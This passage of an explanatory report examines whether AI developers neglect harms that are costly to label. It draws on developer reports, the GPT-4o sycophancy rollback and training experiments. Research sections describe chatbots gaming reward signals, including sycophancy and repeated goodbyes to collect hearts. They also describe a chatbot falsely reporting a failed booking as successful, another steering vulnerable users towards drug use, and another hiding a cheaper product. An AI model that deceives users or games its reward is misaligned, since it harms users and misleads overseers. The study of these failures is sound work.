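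The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how much people changed their beliefs and actions. Only the techniques are visible in the text. To test actions, the researchers asked participants to make a commitment in principle and then one involving money. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and actions, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was.

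Akbulut and colleagues hoped to find a strong link between a model's manipulative phrases and its influence over people, which would let developers judge its potential for manipulation from its text before release. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the same shortcut for other harms, but it did not work reliably for manipulation. A developer who trained a model to use fewer manipulative phrases might leave its influence almost unchanged. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as wrong even when it fails, so such training could still be worthwhile. Belief change is also an imperfect measure of harm, since people can change their minds after hearing a good argument.

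These studies don't measure the delayed part of the harm, because participants reported their final views straight after the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which measured belief change in 1,035 people after manipulative dialogues, has the same limitation, so its results don't distinguish a lasting change of mind from momentary agreement. A follow-up survey a month later would help, but it would delay the results by a month.

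Some obstacles would remain even with more money. Akbulut and colleagues could only study mild effects, because causing participants serious harm would be unethical. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a developer can't assume that results from a test of financial advice in Britain will apply to health advice in India. Even so, Google DeepMind used some of the results in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, so at least one developer has paid for a test with thousands of people as part of a release.

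## What AI developers report, and the reasons they give

AI developers describe their tests and safeguards in documents they release with new models. Google DeepMind calls these model cards, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI and Anthropic call them system cards. They cover private tests that a count of public benchmarks misses.

AI developers' reports are a better record of what the developers chose to publish than of what they did. A company can report the energy it used to train a model without using any less, or spend months training a model not to insult people and never mention it. Mitigation effort here therefore means how much detail developers publish. The exception is OpenAI's account of a failed 2025 update, which describes the training and the release decision.

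### What 186 release reports contain

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored the material that developers published with 186 models between 2018 and September 2025, along with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders such as academics. Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven kinds of impact. On hate speech, for example, a developer would get 0 for publishing nothing, 1 for writing only that it checks for hate speech, 2 for a benchmark result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough about the method for a reader to interpret it. Two people independently scored the same item in 390 cases and agreed in 85% of them.

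A high score means that the developer's report is detailed, and a developer can get one even if its model is unsafe. For example, a developer that found its model often produced slurs would get a 3 if it explained exactly how it found this.

The table covers the release reports only. The averages are calculated from the quarterly scores in the paper.

| Kind of impact | Reports that address it | Average score, all reports | Average score where addressed |
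|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 35% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Working conditions of labellers and moderators | 8% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

Sensitive content ranks first, as the claim about cheap labels predicts. It leads mostly because developers mention it more often. Those who address bias give slightly more detail than those who address sensitive content. Financial cost is a close second in mentions, but a developer could earn a point in that category just by naming the chips it used.

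The bottom of the table fits the claim less well. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%) covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of reliable methods. That could plausibly explain why reports omit the psychological toll of reading violent material all day, but a developer can find out what its contractors pay without a new method, and the paper's appendix lists published standards for judging such work.

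Companies also differ widely on the same harm. Google averaged 2.00 on sensitive content, Mistral averaged 0.45, and xAI, which had three models in the sample, averaged zero. Labeling a hateful reply costs about the same at all three, so the differences must come mainly from something else, such as company policy or willingness to publish.

Outsiders scored much higher for detail than developers, averaging 2.64 against 0.77 for developers' own reports, including later ones. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a developer gets a zero for every subject its release report leaves out, while an academic who studies only bias gets no zeros for the other six. Where developers did address a subject at release, they averaged about 1.7.

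About half of the outsiders' results (1,388 of 2,719) concerned sensitive content. A university's reputation doesn't suffer when someone else's chatbot uses a slur, so fear for a company's reputation can't fully explain this concentration. Ease of testing is a better explanation, since anyone with access to a chatbot can check its replies for hate speech, but only the developer can see its electricity bills. The search for papers may also have added to the imbalance, because it used five terms for sensitive content, including "harm" and "toxic", and only two for working conditions.

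Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society that depend on how a product is used, such as loss of trust or growing inequality. They also left out joint evaluations with outside bodies on subjects such as biosecurity. Their ranking therefore doesn't show whether developers write more about hate speech than about emotional dependence or biological weapons. Those comparisons matter most for the claim about cheap labels, so the table tests that claim only within a narrow range of harms.

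### Reasons given in interviews

The researchers also interviewed ten people about why coverage is uneven. One, who evaluates models at a startup, called the other kinds of impact "fairly nebulous and hard to measure" and said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure once the evaluator has settled on a cultural background. This is the reason that the claim about cheap labels would predict.

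But the same interviewee first pointed to visibility, saying that people know more about sensitive content and see more of it, and so have paid more attention to how to measure it. On this account, attention led to good measures, much as Facebook's spending made hate speech cheaper to flag. Harms with cheap labels could then also be the ones that get a lot of effort, even if nobody chose them because their labels were cheap.

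Others gave reasons that have little to do with measurement:

- **Reputation:** a university researcher said that companies focus on toxicity because it already has a place in their risk management, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputational harm.
- **Product adoption and regulation:** an employee who works on model design said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".
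- **Politics:** the same employee said that bias gets reasonable consideration but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay".
- **Staff:** someone at a non-profit pointed to a lack of researchers to do the work.

The interviews conflict with other evidence on bias. The university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and that "there are no evals" for it. Yet bias was among the first harms for which researchers built large datasets, and outsiders published 465 results on it in this sample alone. The researcher may have meant that no existing test captures bias in context, which is a fair criticism. But developers also report less on bias than they used to. Meta, for example, published detailed bias results with its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vague mentions with its most recent release in the sample. The lack of a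 test that captures context can't explain this decline, because the old tests still exist.

Ten interviews can show which reasons people in the field find plausible, but not how common each reason is. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals. They showed people charts of the trends before asking for an explanation, which could encourage them to come up with reasons that fit the charts. The main text describes all ten as representing model developers, but the appendix lists two academics and one person from a civil society organisation. The remarks about business metrics and politics deserve some extra weight, since employees have little reason to invent unflattering motives for their own industry.

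### The decline in environmental reporting

Environmental cost is a harder test of these explanations because developers had already shown that they could measure it. A report earned at least one point if it gave technical details, such as the type of chip and the running time, from which a reader could estimate the energy used. Making this estimate doesn't require anyone to interpret a conversation or wait months for an outcome.

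The table gives average scores for release reports by year, again calculated from the paper's quarterly figures.

| Year | Models | Environmental cost | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1.43 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

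From 2022 to 2025 the environmental score fell by 86%, compared with 39% for bias and 28% for sensitive content. It had been the highest of the three in 2022. If developers chose what to report by how easy it is to measure, the environmental score should have stayed near the top.

An employee who develops evaluations at another company said that the environment "has become a touchy subject" and that companies that don't want to look bad report nothing about it. Reuel and colleagues likewise conclude that developers can report their environmental impact when they want to, and that their incentives changed.

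Part of the fall comes from which developers are in the sample. Academic and non-profit developers reported far more on the environment than companies did, and the early years contain few models, so a handful of academic releases could raise the average for those years. But the researchers also found declines when they compared each developer's newer releases with its older ones. Some developers may also have published the information later rather than dropped it. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six to eighteen months after release, too late to be counted in the table or to help many customers choose a model.

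Measurement may also have become somewhat harder. One interviewee complained that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal the zip code of their data centre, which affects the environmental cost. Without the location, a precise estimate is harder to make, but developers can still name the chips. Meta's eight models averaged 2.75 on environmental cost, while Anthropic's nine averaged zero.

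The decline is strong evidence that cheap measurement isn't enough to keep a harm in developers' reports. It is weaker evidence about mitigation, because a company that stops publishing its energy use still pays for the energy and has a financial reason to use less. The decline also doesn't rule out that label cost affects other harms. Reporting a harm may require both a cheap measure and a company willing to publish the result, in which case harms that are expensive to measure would face two obstacles and environmental impact only one.

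### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which its training and testing failed to prevent a harm. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users.

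The training had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI already had other signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes users' ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply.

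A modest change in weights can reverse which reply training favors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering reply two points above the candid one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the candid reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and training makes flattery more common.

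A thumbs-up is about the cheapest label a developer can get, because users supply it for nothing, but it records approval rather than harm. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations found that users gave more approval than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Besides drawing attention away from a more expensive label, the cheap one probably rewarded this harm.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release:

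- **Automated tests** measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.
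- **A trial with a small number of users** compared the new version with the old one. These users seemed to like the new one.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published guide to model behavior discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Managers therefore had to choose between good quantitative results and a few testers' unease, and they decided to release the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

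By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Waiting time can't explain this failure, because a reader could recognise the flattery in a reply, and OpenAI's staff did so within three days of the rollout. Researchers have since built several sycophancy tests, so the labels were probably affordable in April 2025 too. The episode is some of the better evidence for the excess version of the claim because OpenAI, like the planner in the budget example, had no measure of a harm it could have afforded to measure.

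However, a commercial motive would have produced the same decision. The decision rested on users' approval, which a company has reason to value for its own sake, and OpenAI might have made it even if a sycophancy test had returned a poor score. The account is also OpenAI's own, and it describes its explanation of the causes as an early assessment. It reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

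OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception and personality, block a launch even when the only evidence is indirect measures or testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had already promised to change how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. Long-term satisfaction would be a better signal than a thumbs-up, but it takes longer to measure and can miss harms such as a user seeing less of her family.

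The promise about behaviour has had some visible results. In April, research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process. By October, OpenAI had turned it into a scored test, and that month it also introduced one for mental health. Five months is a short time to develop such tests, which suggests that low priority had delayed them at least as much as cost.

### System cards in late 2026

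Developers' reports have since grown longer and cover more harms that are expensive to label. The clearest example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The table gives examples of how the card treats different harms.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| A score for each category, for users under 18 | Self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, emotional reliance |
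| A score for other kinds of test | Hateful requests that combine text and images; attempts to get round safety training on biology, violence and cybersecurity |
| A description in prose | Reducing personal information in training data; encouraging teenagers to take breaks during long sessions |
| Monitoring after release | The categories in OpenAI's main content tests; misaligned actions by a model that is using tools |

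Emotional reliance and gore are both categories in OpenAI's scores for teenagers, although gore is much quicker to recognise. Counting categories would therefore not show that the harm that is slower to recognise is neglected. But the scores measure whether replies follow OpenAI's rules, not whether teenagers become less dependent. For example, the model could follow the rule against presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships in every reply, and a teenager could still spend their evenings talking to it. The reminders to take a break address this more directly, but the card gives no figures on whether they work.

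Monitoring after release has a similar limit. OpenAI tracks how the model performs in its test categories once people are using it, and has used what it describes as a significant amount of computing to check the model's use of tools for misaligned behaviour. Both kinds of monitoring examine the model's behaviour but not what later happens to the people who use it.

Some tests go beyond single messages. For self-harm and violence, OpenAI uses conversations in which typically no one message reveals the user's intention but the whole exchange can. It also tests a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Labeling these cases costs more than labeling a single reply. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) show that by October the company was using a benchmark called MentalHealthBench alongside an existing test in which simulated users put the model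 under pressure. Simulated users make long conversations cheap to produce, but these conversations can't directly measure damage to a real person's mental health.

OpenAI replaced its older content tests with harder cases from real conversations because recent models had come close to the maximum score. A developer following the budget example would respond to diminishing returns by moving money towards harms that cost more to label. OpenAI's new mental health tests are consistent with that, but the company also spent more on the familiar categories by building harder tests for them, so the card doesn't show whether spending shifted towards the costlier harms or the familiar ones.

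OpenAI spends six pages of the PDF on the content categories and about 50 on alignment and on whether overseers can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. One alignment test simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks. Page counts are a crude measure, since a simple result needs less explanation, but they are some evidence against the idea that developers mostly report on whatever is cheapest to label. The next major card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), moves the assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, which are expensive to test, from the tenth chapter to near the front.

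Anthropic also gives catastrophic risks a prominent place. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November system card for Anthropic's newest models opens with the evaluations required by the company's policy on catastrophic risks, then covers cybersecurity, and only then safeguards and harmlessness. A later chapter, on models that act through tools, has a subsection on malicious influence campaigns. This comes closer to covering damage to public debate than most safety tests do, but a model can refuse to help the person behind a deliberate campaign, and there is no such person behind the gradual effects of ordinary use.

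In the same card, Anthropic assesses the model's welfare. Labels for this could be among the hardest to obtain, since researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model can be harmed at all. Anthropic reported on it anyway, which shows that a developer with enough interest in a subject will publish on it without an easy or settled measure. The company has also studied Claude conversations to look for a diffuse harm after release.

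In the sample that Reuel and colleagues scored, Google's reports up to September 2025 were on average the most detailed of any developer's, at 1.30 out of 3. They covered working conditions and privacy better than most, but became less detailed over time. The later card for Gemini 3 Pro includes manipulation results, and is one of the few release documents that draw on changes in people's beliefs and actions rather than only scoring the model's text.

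Differences between these documents don't necessarily reflect differences in safety work. None of the headings in the first nine chapters of GPT-6 Astra's card mentions sycophancy, lost skills, energy use or labellers' pay. OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy before each release but had not promised to publish a score, so it may be running the test without reporting the result. It has made no such promise about lost skills in these documents, and a reader can't tell whether the company has looked for that harm and found nothing, or has never looked.

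## Training experiments with cheap signals

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. Researchers can measure a signal's effect by training copies of one model on different signals and comparing the results.

### Training against toxicity scores

Early experiments of this kind used automatic toxicity scores. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a small language model on C4 and tried three ways to make it less toxic:

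- **Filtering the training text:** they removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the output:** a separate classifier scored up to four drafts, and the system returned the first with a low enough score or, failing that, the lowest-scoring one.
- **Steering:** while the model wrote, they adjusted its internal activity away from patterns that a classifier associated with toxicity.

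They then gave each model the openings of sentences from the web and had it continue each one 25 times. For 87% of the toxic openings, the original model wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. The strictest training filter cut this share to 41%, the output filter to 31%, and the two together to 8%.

Human raters agreed that the methods made the text less toxic on average. But after the strongest measures, raters judged most of the outputs with very high Perspective scores to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that Perspective still scored as toxic. A developer who kept pushing the score down might therefore mostly remove harmless text, including text about gay people.

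The strictest filter also made the model about as bad at predicting ordinary text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about female actors. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

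*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem with four methods applied to GPT-2. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. On harmless tweets, steering raised perplexity 2.1-fold for those in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold for those that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations worse when the opening was in African American English, especially for staying on topic.

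Xu and colleagues trace this partly to the bias against African American English that Sap and colleagues had found in toxicity labels. Many abusive comments also name minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat group names as signs of toxicity. Better annotation could help but may cost more. In these experiments, cheap labels for one harm contributed to another harm that the average toxicity score didn't show.

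The models of 2021 were far weaker than current chatbots, but a related bias later appeared in reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies in White-aligned English and on machine translations of those pairs into African American English. The models' accuracy at picking the better reply was 4 percentage points lower on the translations, on average. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal above a reply that gave a PIN when the exchange was in White-aligned English, but scored the reply with the PIN higher when the exchange was in African American English.

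The evidence that reward models penalize the dialect itself is more mixed. All 17 models gave lower scores to the machine translations, but on pairs of texts written by people, 11 scored the African American English version slightly or clearly higher. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from unnatural translations.

Detoxification has also become easier to reuse. *UniDetox* (2025) describes text generated with GPT-2 XL that reduced toxicity in three other models without separate tuning for each. A developer can spread the cost of one round of work over several models, which makes toxicity even cheaper to reduce.

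### Training on immediate approval

Users' reactions cost a developer even less than toxicity labels. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people could attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Users gave a heart to only about one message in 1,000, but the chatbot had enough users for the researchers to collect 100,000. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety.

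They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each. When the heart signal had a small weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a larger weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The safety score fell in both versions. The version with the larger weight also showed reward hacking, or exploiting a quirk in the score. Users often put a heart on a friendly farewell, so the chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over to someone who hadn't finished talking.

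Han and colleagues' choice of signal is evidence for the causal version of the claim about cheap labels. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Hearts predicted whether new users were still active in their second week. The researchers warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model. Availability therefore influenced what they trained on, though they also checked for a link to later behaviour. That link is a weak guide to harm, because users who have become dependent also come back.

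Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependence seems most likely. But the trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot more affectionate while making its conversations shorter. The researchers didn't measure dependence, so the net effect on it is unknown.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with it in a share p of its replies before training. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward for the reply and β is how hard the training pushes. The share of replies that agree then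 changes by

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the replies that agree, m₀ is the average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all replies. Sycophancy rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose the model agrees with the belief 30% of the time before training, and replies that agree always score half a point higher than corrections. Agreement rises to 41% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 4. A small bias among raters can therefore have a large effect if training optimizes strongly enough for the score. If the model never agreed with the belief before training, p is zero and agreement stays at zero.

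A developer who checks only average rewards can miss that training will increase sycophancy. Corrections may score higher on average while a few flattering replies score extremely high, and intensive training favours those few. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising. To apply it, a developer needs to know which of the user's beliefs are false, which is easy to check when she gets a sum wrong but not when she describes a quarrel with her sister.

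*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more extreme behaviour in chatbots trained on approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. Over several rounds, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The starting model, Llama 3 8B, already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the simulated situations.

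In one situation, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

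Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped only partly. The booking chatbot stopped lying about its success, which was easy to recognise as deception. But it learned to deceive users more subtly by talking them out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

These experiments are limited evidence about real products because their users were simulated. The researchers instructed some of these users to reward harmful replies, so the results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many people give it. Han and colleagues report no comparable manipulation in their live test, but they looked mainly at tone and reward hacking and could easily have missed behaviour aimed at a small minority of users.

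### Rating after the consequences

Someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how well the advice will work out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore show the evaluator a simulated outcome first. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is a shopping assistant:

1. A simulated customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbots of two stores about three models. The chatbots can see each model's features, but the customer can't.
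2. The customer buys one of the televisions or none.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer, now knowing the outcome, chooses which store gave the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

Ordinary training on approval leaves out the third step. A chatbot can then win approval by falsely claiming that a cheap television has 8K resolution. With the third step included, the claim doesn't change the outcome the customer sees, so the chatbot gains nothing by making it.

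Liang and colleagues score each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores up to 1, and less if the customer paid more than necessary. In one set of simulations, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had nearly perfect ratings but an average purchase score of −0.71. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings was rated lower but averaged 0.18.

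The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training signal | Rating before outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after outcome (1 to 5) | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

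People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The simulation didn't need to be very accurate. When the researchers replaced the large model that ran it with the small model they were training, the purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the large model's choice of store always matched the majority of 30 people.

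The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because the right answer was in a table of product features. Real participants learned their outcomes within a study of about five minutes. Labeling a reply about a quarrel between sisters would be harder, because the simulation would have to predict, without such a table, whether the user calls her sister less often over the following months.

Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation early matters less the longer it runs. If it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

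γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results of a step, and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. Cutting this limit to a tenth takes about 22 more steps if γ is 0.9, but about 229 if γ is 0.99. Delayed harm matters only if later steps still count for a lot, so it needs long simulations. The result also assumes that the simulated events are realistic, and errors about a person's life can build up over hundreds of steps.

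Training can also go wrong when it relies on incomplete outcomes. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and didn't mention another with the same racks for $770. The customer learned only that the purchase had adjustable racks, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for concealing the cheaper one. Similarly, training would reward the wrong reply if a simulation showed a user cheering up after a conversation but not that she stopped seeing her friends.

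Simulated consequences can therefore replace real ones where the outcome depends on known facts. Before using a simulation for dependence, a developer would have to show that it can predict the results of trials that weren't used to build it. A simulation built on the assumption that more warmth always leads to more attachment would fail to match the trial by Kirk and colleagues. One that passed such tests could save developers a long wait for real outcomes.

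### How a reward model scores different hazards

If a reward model learns mostly from insults and requests for help with crimes, it may underrate harms that are rare in its training data. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) looked for this effect in Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, which includes a reward model's harmlessness score for each conversation. They sorted the conversations by topic and compared three kinds of hazard.

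There were 12,397 conversations about malicious uses, 9,907 about discrimination and hate, and only 1,713 about information hazards, such as revealing private data. Among the most successful attacks, the reward model scored the information hazards as less harmful than the other two kinds. The researchers also tried two jailbreak templates on three chatbots, and the chatbots complied more often with requests for private or sensitive information.

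These results are consistent with the worry about skewed data, but they don't show that the shortage of examples caused the low scores, because the researchers didn't train reward models on different amounts of data about each hazard. The original raters may also have considered revealing an address less serious than explaining how to hurt someone. Label cost doesn't explain the shortage well either, since requests for private data are usually easy to recognise and the attackers chose their own topics.

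Harandizadeh and colleagues excluded the harms most relevant to dependence from their comparison. They started with five categories, but their sorting method agreed poorly with human tags on two of them, misinformation and harms from interaction between people and chatbots. Because these harms were hard to label, the researchers also could not find out whether the reward model neglected them.

### Whether safety training transfers between harms

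Skewed labels would matter less if training against one harm also reduced others. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with harmful prompts written by native speakers. Some involve "global" harms, which people everywhere would recognise, such as a request for a way to commit suicide. Others involve "local" harms, which require knowledge of a culture to recognise. One prompt in Filipino, for example, asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated, which is hard to judge without knowing that they are an indigenous group whom the education system has left out.

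The researchers trained a model in six languages, with safety examples making up 15% of the training data. The table shows how much harmful replies fell from the original model's level with the training method that best balanced safety and general performance.

| Safety examples used | Fall in global harms | Fall in local harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| Local only | 77.8% | 71.1% |
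| Both | 64.3% | 59.7% |

Training on either kind of harm greatly reduced the other. Local examples, which take more knowledge to label, worked better even against global harms. If the two runs used the same number of examples and labels have diminishing returns as in the budget example, a global example was about 72% as effective as a local one against both kinds of harm. It would then be better to buy global examples whenever local ones cost more than about 1.4 times as much. When transfer is this strong, buying cheaper labels can be the best way to reduce the harm that is expensive to label.

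The exact figures are uncertain. Adding global examples to local ones made the results worse, which is hard to explain. Local examples outperformed global ones against global harms by 11.6 percentage points, but by only 4.7 with a simpler training method. GPT-4, which judged the replies, flagged only about half as many as human annotators did, although the annotators also found a large improvement.

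*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers a possible explanation for transfer. It concludes that different types of harmful response share a mechanism inside the model. To test transfer, the researchers prune the model, which means removing selected parts of it. They choose those parts using requests from one category of harm, excluding any that also belong to a second category, and then test the pruned model on the second. If one mechanism produces many kinds of harmful response, training that weakens it for bomb-making could also weaken it for fraud.

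However, both studies concern harm that a reader can recognise in the text, and most of it starts with a request that the model should refuse. The experiments with simulated users are a harder test. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the approval training, up to 75% of the total. These cheap labels improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks but hardly changed its harmful behaviour towards vulnerable users in the therapy-like conversations.

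Training on a cheap signal can also change behaviour on other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots only on shopping, then tested whether they would reveal private email addresses. The original model declined to do so in 62% of cases, the one trained on immediate ratings in 58%, and the one trained with hindsight in 71%. Sycophancy moved in the same directions, but by less. Honesty learned from product facts, which are cheap to check, may therefore carry over to some other behaviour.

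Researchers do not yet know whether training a chatbot against toxicity changes how dependent users become. A developer could test this by training two copies of a chatbot, one with far more toxicity labels than the other, and randomly assigning users to one of them for a month. The trial could be less than half the size of the one by Kirk and colleagues and still have a good chance of detecting a difference in dependence of 0.20 standard deviations.

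## Costly-to-label harms that receive heavy mitigation

Developers put much effort into mitigating several harms that only specialists or large trials can measure, including help with weapons, bad replies to people in a mental health crisis, and manipulation. Label cost alone therefore doesn't decide where they put their effort. Mitigation effort here means specialists' time, trials and deployed safeguards.

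### Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

The expensive label for weapons misuse is whether a chatbot's answer would let someone succeed who would otherwise have failed, a difference researchers call uplift. Developers cannot wait for an attack to find out, so they use stand-ins such as uplift trials. In these trials, one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts the same task without it, and specialists grade the results.

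Such a trial would be inexpensive for a large company. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for chatbot trials. If each person worked for 16 hours at $50 an hour, paying them would cost about $101,000, close to the $98,100 paid to participants in the 28-day ChatGPT trial. But the uplift trial would take only days. Labels for biological misuse are expensive mainly because they require expertise, while labels for dependence also take longer to collect.

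Developers tie these tests to release decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Before Google can release such a model externally, it must make a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards make the risk acceptable, and a governance body must accept it.

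METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an idea of what the safeguards involve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote it as a template for a hypothetical developer. For a model that could help non-experts kill more than 100 people with chemical or biological weapons, the developer would:

- filter hazardous chemical and biological text out of the training data
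- check the identity of users who want advanced help in these fields
- train the model to refuse, and screen both requests and replies
- monitor use and ban people who try to build weapons
- confirm that thousands of hours of red teaming can't find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past the safeguards.

A thousand hours of red teaming costs $150,000 at the specialist's fee of $150 an hour assumed earlier. The same money would buy 300,000 abuse labels at $0.50 each.

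METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already put safeguards in place because their models *might* have reached this level of danger. They acted without a settled label, whereas the planner in the budget example had no measure of dependence and treated it as zero. The obvious reason for the companies' caution is that one mistake could kill many people.

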